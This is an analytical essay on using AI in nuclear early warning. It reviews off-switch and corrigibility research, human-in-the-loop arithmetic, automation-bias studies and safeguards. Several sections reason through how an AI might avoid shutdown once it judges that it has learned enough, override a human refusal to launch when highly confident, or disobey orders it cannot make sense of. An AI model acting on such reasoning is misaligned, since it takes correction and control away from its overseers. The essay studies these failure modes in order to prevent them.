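Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI with more doubt than the evidence justifies makes worse choices and becomes less useful, so designers shouldn't simply make it very unsure of itself. A warning system that always reported deep uncertainty would ask its operators about everything, including stray tracks they now throw out routinely. It needs the right amount of doubt about the particular alarm it is assessing, and the record of real faults is too short to show how much that is.

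### When the human sees the same faulty data

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows *U*. A president doesn't know whether missiles are coming, and may see only a display that the AI has prepared. If the AI is 99.9% sure that an attack is real, and people would catch a share *r* of false alarms, asking them can add at most 0.10 × *r*. If they see only the AI's corrupted output, *r* may be close to zero, and asking would then add almost nothing.

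In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They proved that if the human's information adds nothing to the AI's, there is a best joint strategy in which the AI never asks the human, and that if the AI's information adds nothing to the human's, there is one in which it always asks.

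The cases in between are less intuitive. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and the assistant knows which one the code was written for. The table gives the value of running the code.

| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

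All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new system, the average rises to 1.75. The user can learn something about the code from whether the assistant asks, so asking less often makes each question more informative.

Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information makes the AI ask less often. So giving presidents better data might not make an AI consult them more, though it should make their answers more useful.

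The proofs assume that the AI knows how the human's information relates to its own. During a false warning, it might be wrong about that too. It might calculate that the president has no information to add while a technician is telling the president's staff about a bad software update. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in a footnote. A robot that knows exactly what its human wants could still choose something disastrous if it lacks a fact the human has.

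### Learning enough to stop asking

*Problem of fully updated deference* sets out another objection, that the AI might learn so much about what people want that it no longer sees a reason to ask. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the off-switch game.

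An AI might be unsure whether its president wants to retaliate at once, wait for explosions, or never retaliate. If it prepares to launch and sees the president reach for the off switch, it can rule out that the president wants to retaliate at once. It has a good reason to let the president switch it off, because the president knows something it doesn't.

But the AI has a better option, which is to learn what the president wants and then act on that knowledge itself. It could study every speech, war plan and exercise until more evidence would no longer change its conclusions. It would then learn nothing from the president's objections. If it expected to reach that point, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off now.

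Although this would be harmless if the AI always reached the right answer, it is dangerous if the AI started with bad assumptions that no available evidence would correct. In a false warning, an AI can have learned everything the available evidence shows about its leaders' wishes and still be wrong about the attack, because that evidence includes the corrupted data.

The post *Fully updated deference is not a strong argument* argues that this problem is not a reason for designers to reject uncertainty about human wishes. Christiano commented that uncertainty alone doesn't keep an AI correctable once it has taken in all the evidence, so designers still need a way of learning that reaches the right conclusions. For nuclear warning, that would have to include learning about faults that nobody has seen.

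A related mistake is to treat a human refusal only as evidence about whether an attack is real. Suppose people refuse 90% of proposed launches when the alarm is false and 5% when the attack is real. A refusal then divides the odds of a real attack by 18. If an AI needs odds of 100:1 to launch, one that was 99.9% sure of an attack would stand down, because the refusal would lower its odds from 999:1 to about 56:1. An AI that was 99.9999% sure would still have odds of about 56,000:1, so it would launch if it had the power to override the refusal.

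### When disobedience helps

AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises their requirements: the system should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause that press, pass the same property to any new agents it creates, and otherwise pursue its goal.

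There is a serious case for an AI sometimes disobeying people. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. It proves that a robot with an accurate model of her can do better by inferring her preferences from her orders than by always obeying. The robot can gain this advantage only if it sometimes disobeys her.

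The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models left out things the human cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant things as well erred towards obedience, but still did better than those that always obeyed.

In their analysis, a robot of this kind will not follow even the first order if the order makes no sense under any of the preferences it considers possible. During a false warning, an AI certain that missiles were coming and that its leaders would want to retaliate could not make sense of an order to hold fire, and would have to attribute it to human error. It could make sense of the order if its model included broken sensors or leaders who reject revenge.

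Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model of what humans want is missing considerations. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations, and checks how often it would have preferred to disobey the first order it received. If that happens too often, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying. Nuclear commanders could run such a test in exercises, but they might behave differently in a real attack.

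Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reaches a similarly cautious result, showing that a system learning human values from an incorrect model may not obey a command to shut down.

### The 2018 exchange on what to check

Even an AI that wants to consult people has to know when to do so. Researchers debated this in 2018 in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a forum post in which Wei Dai doubted that Christiano's plan for training helpful AI would work.

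A commenter called zhukeepa argued that a corrigible AI must almost always recognise when a person would consider an action high-impact, so that it can check with them first. He called this high-impact calibration. He thought an AI could learn it only by sharing much of the person's way of seeing the world, because it would have to generalise from a few training examples to unfamiliar situations. Otherwise it could try to help and still cause a catastrophe. He compared this to a founder hiring a chief executive who has plenty of business experience but no feel for what makes the company work.

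Christiano disagreed. He thought an AI could recognise most such cases from "simple arguments about irreversibility and resource consumption". For example, an AI would need great sophistication to work out which binding agreements are good, but very little to notice that signing one is a big deal. He added that the AI in zhukeepa's argument seemed worse at this than existing machine learning systems.

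Christiano is clearly right about the launch itself. It is hard to think of an action more obviously irreversible than firing a nuclear missile, and an AI would have to be strangely incompetent not to see that its leaders would want a say in the decision.

But irreversibility doesn't settle what to do while the AI waits for an answer. If an attack is real, the loss of silos and leaders may also be irreversible, and it could happen within minutes. An AI that believed the warning could agree that launching was a momentous step and still conclude that waiting was more dangerous. Irreversibility is the strongest reason to wait if the AI also recognises that submarines could retaliate later, whereas nobody can call back a missile.

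Zhukeepa's worry applies better to the smaller decisions that come before a launch. A warning system labels a track, drops a contradictory reading, or leaves a caveat out of a summary. None of these looks irreversible, and an AI that checked every one with a person would be useless. Yet one of them could be the error that leads to war. The false warnings of June 1980 began when a chip changed a few digits in routine messages. It takes much more understanding to recognise which of thousands of small choices matters in a crisis than to recognise that a launch matters.

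Christiano also accepted in the exchange that an AI trying to do what people wanted could, in principle, wipe out humanity by mistake, and he thought any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow for this. He had already granted in *Corrigibility* that a learned tendency to accept correction doesn't protect against failures of reliability.

That essay makes a better argument for asking than the off-switch game does. Christiano describes an AI that turns off when its overseer presses the button simply because the overseer prefers it. The AI doesn't need to learn anything from the button first. He thinks even an AI with a poor model of human values could easily predict this preference.

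An AI would struggle to predict whether a particular president would retaliate after a nuclear attack. But governments have said publicly that people must decide whether to launch, so the AI should easily predict that the president would want to be asked.

### Agents that ask for help

Researchers have begun building agents that decide when to ask for help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reviews several such projects and argues that an AI should recognise unfamiliar situations and either ask for help or take a safe fallback action.

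In one experiment, Plaut's team used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent got it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent skilfully jumped over obstacles and ran past it to the right-hand wall. It had learned to reach the wall, and nothing in its training distinguished that goal from the intended one.

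The researchers then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level, and compared methods for choosing when. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its confidence in its next move was low. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step, so an agent stuck for a while was likely to get help. Some sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place was too subtle a change for them to detect.

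These results don't transfer well to nuclear warning. The first simple method fails if the AI is confidently wrong, as it is in the false warning. The second worked only because running to the wall did no harm, but an AI with launch authority could do all its damage before it had been stuck for long.

Language models have done better at stopping. In another of the projects, the researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved using software tools and told them they could quit. A prompt that spelled out when to quit, such as when the model couldn't rule out harmful consequences, raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut points out that the models may have become safer simply because the prompt reminded them about safety.

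Plaut and colleagues also prove that asking for help can work when mistakes are irreparable. An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot reliably avoid permanent disaster if one of its first two options leads there and nothing indicates which. If it can ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations, it can perform almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, and that it can measure similarity perfectly. An agent trained on simulated attacks might have mistaken the leaked test data of 1979 for a familiar situation and not asked for help.

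The mentor must also be available and know what to do. Without a mentor, Plaut's agents fall back on an action known to be safe. For a country with submarines that could retaliate later, the safe action is to hold fire, but a country that expected to lose all its weapons might not consider that safe.

### A fixed rule never to launch unasked

A simpler approach is to forbid the AI to launch without a human order, however sure it is. This rule doesn't depend on the AI being well calibrated, understanding its leaders, or correctly estimating the value of asking them.

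In the worked example, there are about five false double alarms for every real attack in peacetime. If a launch is again worth 1 when the attack is real and −100 when it isn't, an AI that fired on every double alarm would lose roughly 500 for each 1 it gained.

In the crisis version, real attacks outnumber false double alarms by 200 to 1. Firing on every double alarm would gain 200 for every 100 it lost, so following the rule would be worse than firing if nobody could answer in time. But if advisers had overestimated the chance of an attack tenfold, firing would gain only 20 for every 100 lost, and following the rule would be better again. An AI in the crisis could not reliably tell which of these situations it was in.

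Some recent work on shutdown takes a similar approach. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares the shutdown command to an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that ranks an AI's aims in strict order and doesn't require the AI to be unsure of human preferences. If such a ranking put obeying a refusal above defending the country, no degree of belief in an attack could justify overriding the refusal.

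A fixed rule is too crude for most of what people want from AI. Stuart Armstrong argued in *The limits of corrigibility* that, outside a few simple examples, an AI can't be corrigible in a strong sense without working out human values. Refusing to launch without an order is one of the simple examples, because the AI can tell whether its leaders have given an order without knowing what they value.

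The word "unasked" leaves a loophole in the rule. A president who switched on the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose could say that the machine had been asked, because the instruction was given in advance. To close that loophole, the rule would have to require a new order from an authorised person after the warning. A letter of last resort would not meet that requirement if a machine were reading it, although it might still be acceptable for a submarine commander who could wait and look for other evidence.

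The rule also doesn't protect against a mistaken order. If a president had believed the false warnings of June 1980 and ordered a launch, an AI that always obeyed would have passed on the order, even if it had sensor data showing no attack. But if the AI were allowed to refuse, a faulty one could block retaliation against a real attack, and no government is likely to accept that.

An AI that can only guess what humans want could at least object. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an AI not cause its own shutdown, on the grounds that encouraging shutdown may be right when the AI's actions would lead to catastrophe. A warning system built on this principle could tell the president that its sensors contradicted the display, or that its data looked corrupted and people should disconnect it. It would then leave the decision to humans.

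## What a human in the loop adds, and when the check fails

If a warning system leaves the launch decision to humans, its safety depends on how often they would act on a false warning. Requiring a human somewhere in the process doesn't by itself make the system safe, because that person may have very little control over the machine.

### Approval, veto and advice

People can share control with a machine in three ways, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

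| Arrangement | What the machine does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Proposes a launch and waits for a person to agree | No launch |
| Veto | Launches at a deadline unless a person stops it | Launch |
| Advice | Assesses the warning and may recommend a response, which a person must order | No launch |

Strictly, "human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. The officers in Perimeter's bunker have that power if they are free to refuse. A president who switched on the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would have a veto at most. The American plans made public so far are for systems that give advice.

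A person can say no under either approval or a veto, but a veto lets the launch go ahead if the person doesn't answer. Suppose that during a false alarm there is a 20% chance that nobody can reach the person in time, and that a person who does answer wrongly lets the launch go ahead 1% of the time. With approval, the chance of a mistaken launch is 80% of 1%, or 0.8%. With a veto, it is about 21%, because every unanswered call ends in a launch. In a real attack, a veto makes retaliation more likely, because the machine would launch even if the person were dead.

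AI that only gives advice cannot fire weapons, which makes it seem safer, but its influence may be harder to notice. Someone who approves a machine's proposal knows that a machine made it. Shanahan warns that AI in intelligence and conventional weapons systems could shape how leaders understand a crisis without their knowing it.

### How many false alarms would get through

The value of human approval comes down to one multiplication:

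*mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × chance that a person approves a false alarm*

In the worked example, shared faults make both kinds of sensor report a false attack about 0.026 times a year, or once every 38 years. The table shows what happens to these false alarms.

| Share of false alarms approved | Mistaken launches per year | Average gap | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
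| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (the machine fires by itself) | 0.026 | 38 years | 73% |
| 50% | 0.013 | 76 years | 48% |
| 1% | 0.00026 | 3,800 years | 1.3% |

Even a person who approves half of the false alarms halves the number of mistaken launches. But that still leaves an even chance of nuclear war within a lifetime of service, and a government could truthfully say its system has a human in the loop whether that person approves 50% of false alarms or 1%.

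Adding people helps only if they can make different mistakes. If three officials must all agree and each independently approves half of the false alarms, only 1 in 8 gets through, or about one every 300 years. But if all three read the same corrupted display, they could make the same mistake, like sensors with a shared fault, and close to half of the false alarms could still get through.

The approval rate would also rise in a crisis, even if nobody panicked. In the example's crisis, two alarms justify a 99.5% belief in an attack. Someone who required 99% confidence to launch and had no other information would therefore approve a launch every time both alarms were false, without making any error of reasoning.

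### The cost of refusing a real warning

A person can also refuse to act when the attack is real, so a human check is useful only if the person can tell true warnings from false ones. Someone who approves half of all warnings at random halves the launches on false warnings, but also halves the launches in response to real attacks.

The table adds up the results for people who make different mistakes, again counting a launch as 1 if the attack is real and −100 if it isn't. Its columns use the same mix of real attacks and doubly confirmed false alarms as the worked example.

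| What the person approves | Peacetime (1 real attack, 5 false alarms) | Crisis (200 real attacks, 1 false alarm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | −499 | 100 |
| Half of everything | −250 | 50 |
| 1% of false alarms, 90% of real ones | −4 | 179 |
| 1% of false alarms, 50% of real ones | −4.5 | 99 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In peacetime, refusing real warnings hardly matters. Even a person who approves only 1% of false alarms does more harm than good by launching on warning, so the best policy is to refuse every warning. To justify launching, the person would have to be about 500 times as likely to approve a real warning as a false one.

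In a crisis, refusing half of the real warnings cancels the whole benefit of catching the false ones. This is the strongest argument for worrying about overcautious humans, but it depends on the 200-to-1 ratio. If advisers had overestimated the chance of an attack tenfold, approving everything would score −80, while the person who refused half of the real warnings would score 9.

A hesitant officer also does less harm if the country has submarines that could retaliate later.

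### What makes people refuse a false alarm

**Independent information.** In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the display with satellite and radar data that the fault had not touched. Without such data, even perfect judgment can't always distinguish a false warning from a real one. Suppose that 1 in 5 of the faults that trigger both sensors also corrupt everything else the person can see. The approval rate then can't fall much below 20%, which means one mistaken launch in 190 years, unless the person distrusts warnings on principle. Knowing that relations with the other side are calm is also independent information, and no computer fault can corrupt it, but it isn't available in a crisis.

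A human check can take too long. The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer than a land-based missile's flight. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, describes a proposal called "default-to-delay", which would automatically slow the process when readings are anomalous. A real first strike would also produce anomalous readings, so the rule would slow the response to a real attack.

Teaching people how a system fails helps them recognise a failure. Training that consists of following the display quickly and correctly can have the opposite effect, because every exercise then rewards people for believing the display.

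**Permission to doubt.** The American operators' checklists in June 1980 apparently gave them no way to express doubt. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, the protocol in Petrov's bunker was to report an alarm up the chain of command at once. Officers will presumably express doubt less often if they have to break a rule to do so than if their form has a space for it.

### What Petrov's decision proves

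Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who insist on a human in the loop are presumably imagining someone like Petrov. Petrov did what such a person should do and disbelieved a computer warning issued with high confidence.

But he could draw on knowledge that was not on the screen. He expected a real attack to be much larger, and according to Nazir and Imtiaz, he also understood how the satellites worked and knew they could fail. They contrast him with a senior official who receives a 94% estimate from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. That official can question the estimate only by doubting the model as a whole.

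Petrov's main argument would also have failed if the display had falsely shown 1,400 missiles, as NORAD's reportedly did in 1979, because the size of the attack would have been a reason to believe the warning. And he put the chance of a real attack at 50%, so his decision was partly a gamble.

One correct refusal is very weak evidence of how the average officer would act. The formula used earlier for a system that has never failed in testing also applies to people. After one false alarm that an officer correctly refused to approve, the true approval rate could still be as high as 95%. Adding the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995 makes four without a launch, which is consistent with an approval rate of up to 53%. The historical record therefore can't rule out the 50% rate in the table. To show that officers approve fewer than 1% of false alarms, a government would need about 300 realistic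 tests in a row without an approval, and the people taking them would have to believe that the attack was real.

This arithmetic is a little unfair to the officers because it leaves out their reasoning. Other competent people would probably have noticed the same contradictions in 1979 and 1980. But as far as is publicly known, satellites and radars did not both indicate an attack in any of the four alarms, so nobody knows how people would respond to the kind of false alarm the table counts.

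### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

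In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe the accident as a case of too little trust in a machine, though it is sometimes cited as a case of too much. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Humans already had the final say, so a rule requiring it would not have saved the passengers.

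In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the system that tracks aircraft and tells friends from enemies, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. The second cause is a fault in the organisation. If standing procedures require a crew to trust the software more than it deserves, even an unbiased operator who follows them will make the mistake.

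A more recent case shows that people can be slow to correct an error even after someone notices it. In the Red Sea in late 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American jets for incoming missiles. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship fired at two of them and hit one. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group saw that a supposed missile carried the marking of a friendly aircraft, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to the Navy investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

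The investigators found that the captain had low situational awareness and that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (The Washington Times, 2025). Their findings don't show that the crew deferred to a computer, so they are evidence about people under pressure more than about automation bias. Five minutes could be most of the time a president has to decide whether to retaliate.

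Accidents can't show how common these mistakes are, so researchers have turned to experiments. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant looked at partly hidden pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether they were friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

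Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the adviser was an AI, people who were least familiar with AI switched 19% of the time, compared with 29% for those with moderate familiarity and 22% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more have learned its limits. Switching was not necessarily an error, because the advice could be right.

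In 2025, Kahn and colleagues studied the errors by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the earlier sample. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| Result with an AI adviser | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
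| Same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for differences such as age and AI background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. This is probably an exaggeration, because their count of rounds matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. That total would include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

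The gap between cadets and the public is more convincing and suggests that training could help. It doesn't prove this, because the cadets also did better in practice rounds and took the test three years after the public did. The experiment couldn't detect errors of omission either.

If people approved doubly confirmed false alarms at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, the worked example would have a mistaken launch about once in 460 years. At the public's rate, it would have one about every 210 years. Mistaken launches could be much rarer than this, because a president would take the decision far more seriously than a student earning a fraction of a course mark. They could also be much more common, because a president shown corrupted data could not find the right answer by looking carefully, as the students could.

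Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Trusting tested systems more is generally sensible, but it offers little protection against a rare fault in a well-tested warning system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies.

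A better AI can therefore weaken the human check. Suppose it removes 80% of ordinary false alarms, and the officers come to trust it so much that they approve 5% of those that remain instead of 1%. Ordinary false alarms would then cause as many mistaken launches as before. Alarms caused by shared faults, which the software doesn't remove, would cause five times as many.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

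*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account that an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

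Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. In the passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake about the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship went on its way. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

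CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the ship's destination is unknown. Keating notes that it isn't clear exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or what led officials to the error. The chatbot may have misread a real document rather than invented something, though some outlets call the error a hallucination.

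The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Many outlets carried the story, but they relied on CNN, so their reports don't independently confirm it. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

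An analyst made this error while using a chatbot. It did not involve a sensor fault or a warning of nuclear attack. The claim that it "almost started a war" is one anonymous person's judgment. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute with China, but both governments would have had to make several more decisions before going to war.

The incident is still useful evidence about human checks because it involved at least two. The analyst was a human in the loop and passed on a false conclusion, which the officials who reread the report caught. They seem to have succeeded because they checked the intelligence behind the report, and because a ship moves slowly enough to give them time to do so. A president with a few minutes to decide might have only the finished report.

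The format made the error harder to see. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't brief people on their uncertainty. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

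The mistake may not have been isolated. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

### Essential safeguard or formality

Almost everyone who writes about AI and nuclear weapons wants a human to make the launch decision. Shanahan gives the fullest reasons: people understand context and cause, have common sense, and can make moral judgments, abilities Shanahan doesn't think machines can replicate. The record of false alarms supports at least the point about context. Having a human decide also leaves someone answerable for the decision, which no arrangement between machines would do.

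Sceptics usually accept keeping a human in the loop but doubt that the human will do much. Keating calls faith in a human in the loop a "comforting line of thinking" and sees the ship incident as a textbook case of automation bias. That reading is plausible but goes beyond what is known about the analyst. Nazir and Imtiaz object that a promise about the moment of launch doesn't address the information leaders receive in the minutes before it.

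The sceptics' other evidence comes from conventional war. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets chosen by an AI system called Lavender, although the system was wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They also think the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept, which would mean that the humans had real control but used it badly.

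The same argument has arisen over an American strike that killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. Outdated data in the targeting system probably caused the strike. Military Times reports that the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, though many teams may have worked in parallel. People demanding an explanation asked whether a human had verified the target but had not received an official answer. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blame people, not software.

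These cases apply only partly to nuclear warning. Approving hundreds of targets a day can become routine, and so can dismissing the stray tracks that missile-warning operators see all the time. But a president would face an apparent first strike perhaps once. The danger then would be pressure from a short deadline, an unfamiliar decision and advisers who had all read the same assessment, rather than boredom.

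The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Requiring human approval can't lead to more mistaken launches than letting the same machine fire by itself, and will nearly always lead to fewer. But an AI whose recommendations need human approval can lead to more mistaken launches than having no AI at all. If officers looking at separate satellite and radar displays would approve a launch in 1% of false alarms, and an AI's confident summary raised that to 10%, mistaken launches would become ten times as common even though a human still made every decision.

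## Safeguards in equipment, forces and agreements

People asked to approve a launch are more likely to decide well if someone has removed the bad data and there is still time to check the rest. Warning crews have procedures for catching their own errors, and commanders can limit what any one person or computer can launch. Governments can also choose weapons and policies that give them longer to decide.

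### Stopping errors in warning reports

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction is the best public guide to how US warning crews handle mistakes. Most of the error procedures Hayes quotes from it are for the system that warns troops abroad, and newer procedures may have replaced them.

**Keeping test data apart.** In an exercise, a crew can begin its voice report by saying "exercise" three times. This tells people on the call that the report is part of a test, but software needs a label in the data itself, and every program that copies or merges the data has to preserve that label. Running tests on separate machines, as the Air Force decided to do after the 1979 alarm, is safer, but those tests may miss a fault in the live system.

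A Strategic Command office also strictly controls changes to the warning system, partly through boards that review its configuration. Such a board might have stopped the bad software update in the opening scenario. But a machine-learning model retrained every few weeks would need a new review each time, and known faults would remain during a slow review.

**Two-action release.** In peacetime, an operator must take two actions to send a missile report, which can be as simple as pressing the release button twice. Hayes points out that this differs from the two-person rule because the same operator takes both actions. It can catch an accidental press but not a mistake of judgment, since an operator who believes a false track is real will press the button again.

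The site commander's option to drop the second action in a crisis or war is hard to defend. The troops receiving the warning may have only minutes to take shelter, but a second press should take no more than a few seconds. Dropping it saves very little time and removes some protection against stray reports when they could be most dangerous.

For an AI that sends its own reports, a second press would be useless, because a program that releases a false report would do so again when asked to confirm it. A closer equivalent would be a separate program that checks each report against the raw sensor data before sending it.

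**Cancelling false reports.** A crew that reports a nonexistent missile must immediately send a cancellation message and then announce the cancellation on a conference call. Some people may not hear it. Under the instruction, staff should expect no response from some users, particularly during real events. If someone on the call doesn't answer, the crew says "Nothing Heard", moves on to the next person, and normally tries to reach the missing person on another line.

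AI would make a false report harder to cancel. A message can withdraw the original report, but a model may already have used it in an assessment, and another program may have put that assessment into a briefing. A record of where each piece of data came from, which the Defense Innovation Unit wants in its new software, would let engineers trace and withdraw those conclusions, but it would not help much if the president had already heard the briefing.

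**Shutting off a faulty feed.** If a fault keeps producing false reports, the crew must stop them, and can do so by disabling the equipment that sends them until someone fixes it. Agahi suggests using AI to look for malfunctioning sensors. Such software could help the crew notice a fault sooner.

A disabled feed can't report a real attack either. Under the instruction, failing to report a real missile is a "mission failure", while reporting one that doesn't exist is only a "false report". Crews may reasonably conclude that their superiors consider the first mistake worse, and so hesitate to switch a feed off.

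In the worked example with two sensors, if one were shut off, commanders who still required two sensors to agree could not confirm any attack. They could accept the remaining sensor alone, but they would then get a false report about every two years instead of every 38 years.

Other officers might also mistake the silence for the start of an attack, as NORAD was once prepared to do. The instruction reduces this danger by requiring crews to report any outage they expect to last more than two minutes, along with its cause and expected end.

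### Limiting what one person or computer can launch

In his July 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) proposed keeping AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and forbidding the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. Physical disconnection is an attractive rule because engineers can check whether a cable exists much more easily than they can check whether a model will ever make a particular mistake.

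Keeping AI disconnected from nuclear weapons would stop it from firing them on a false warning, but would not stop it from convincing a president to fire them. It would also be awkward to apply. The Defense Innovation Unit's planned software would feed directly into automated command systems, apparently for missile defence, where an interceptor may have to launch within minutes. Interceptors and nuclear weapons rely on many of the same networks, so connecting the software only to interceptors might require building separate equipment.

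Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, looks to nuclear command for ways to protect future armies of autonomous weapons. In such an army, a mistake at the top could spread without any soldier questioning it. Torges describes three kinds of safeguard, and they help to very different degrees against a false warning:

- **Authentication** ensures that forces obey only genuine orders. It is no help here, because a president who believes a false warning will give a genuine order.
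- **Limits on reach** restrict how much of the force any one commander or computer controls. They would make a mistaken launch smaller, which might leave a chance to stop the war. But even a few missiles could bring a full reply, and dividing control makes it harder to organise retaliation after a real attack.
- **Checks on the order itself** require more than one person to agree, or let subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. These could stop a mistaken launch, although a missile crew has little way of knowing whether the attack it has been told about is real.

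The usual objection to requiring several approvers is that one of them may be out of reach during a real attack. How serious this problem is depends on the approval rule. Suppose that each approver accepts every real alarm and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones, and that each has a 90% chance of being reached in time.

| Who must approve | False alarms that lead to a launch | Real attacks answered in time |
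| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 9% | 90% |
| All of three people | 0.07% | 73% |
| Any two of three people | 2.3% | 97% |

Compared with relying on one person, requiring agreement from any two of three prevents about three-quarters of mistaken launches. It also makes retaliation more likely, because losing touch with one person no longer blocks it.

The figures assume that the three approvers make mistakes independently and are not all in the same city when the missiles land. If half of each approver's mistakes came from displays convincing enough to fool all three, the 2.3% in the last row would rise to 5.5%, which is still better than 9%. Giving the approvers different sources of information would help more than adding a fourth approver.

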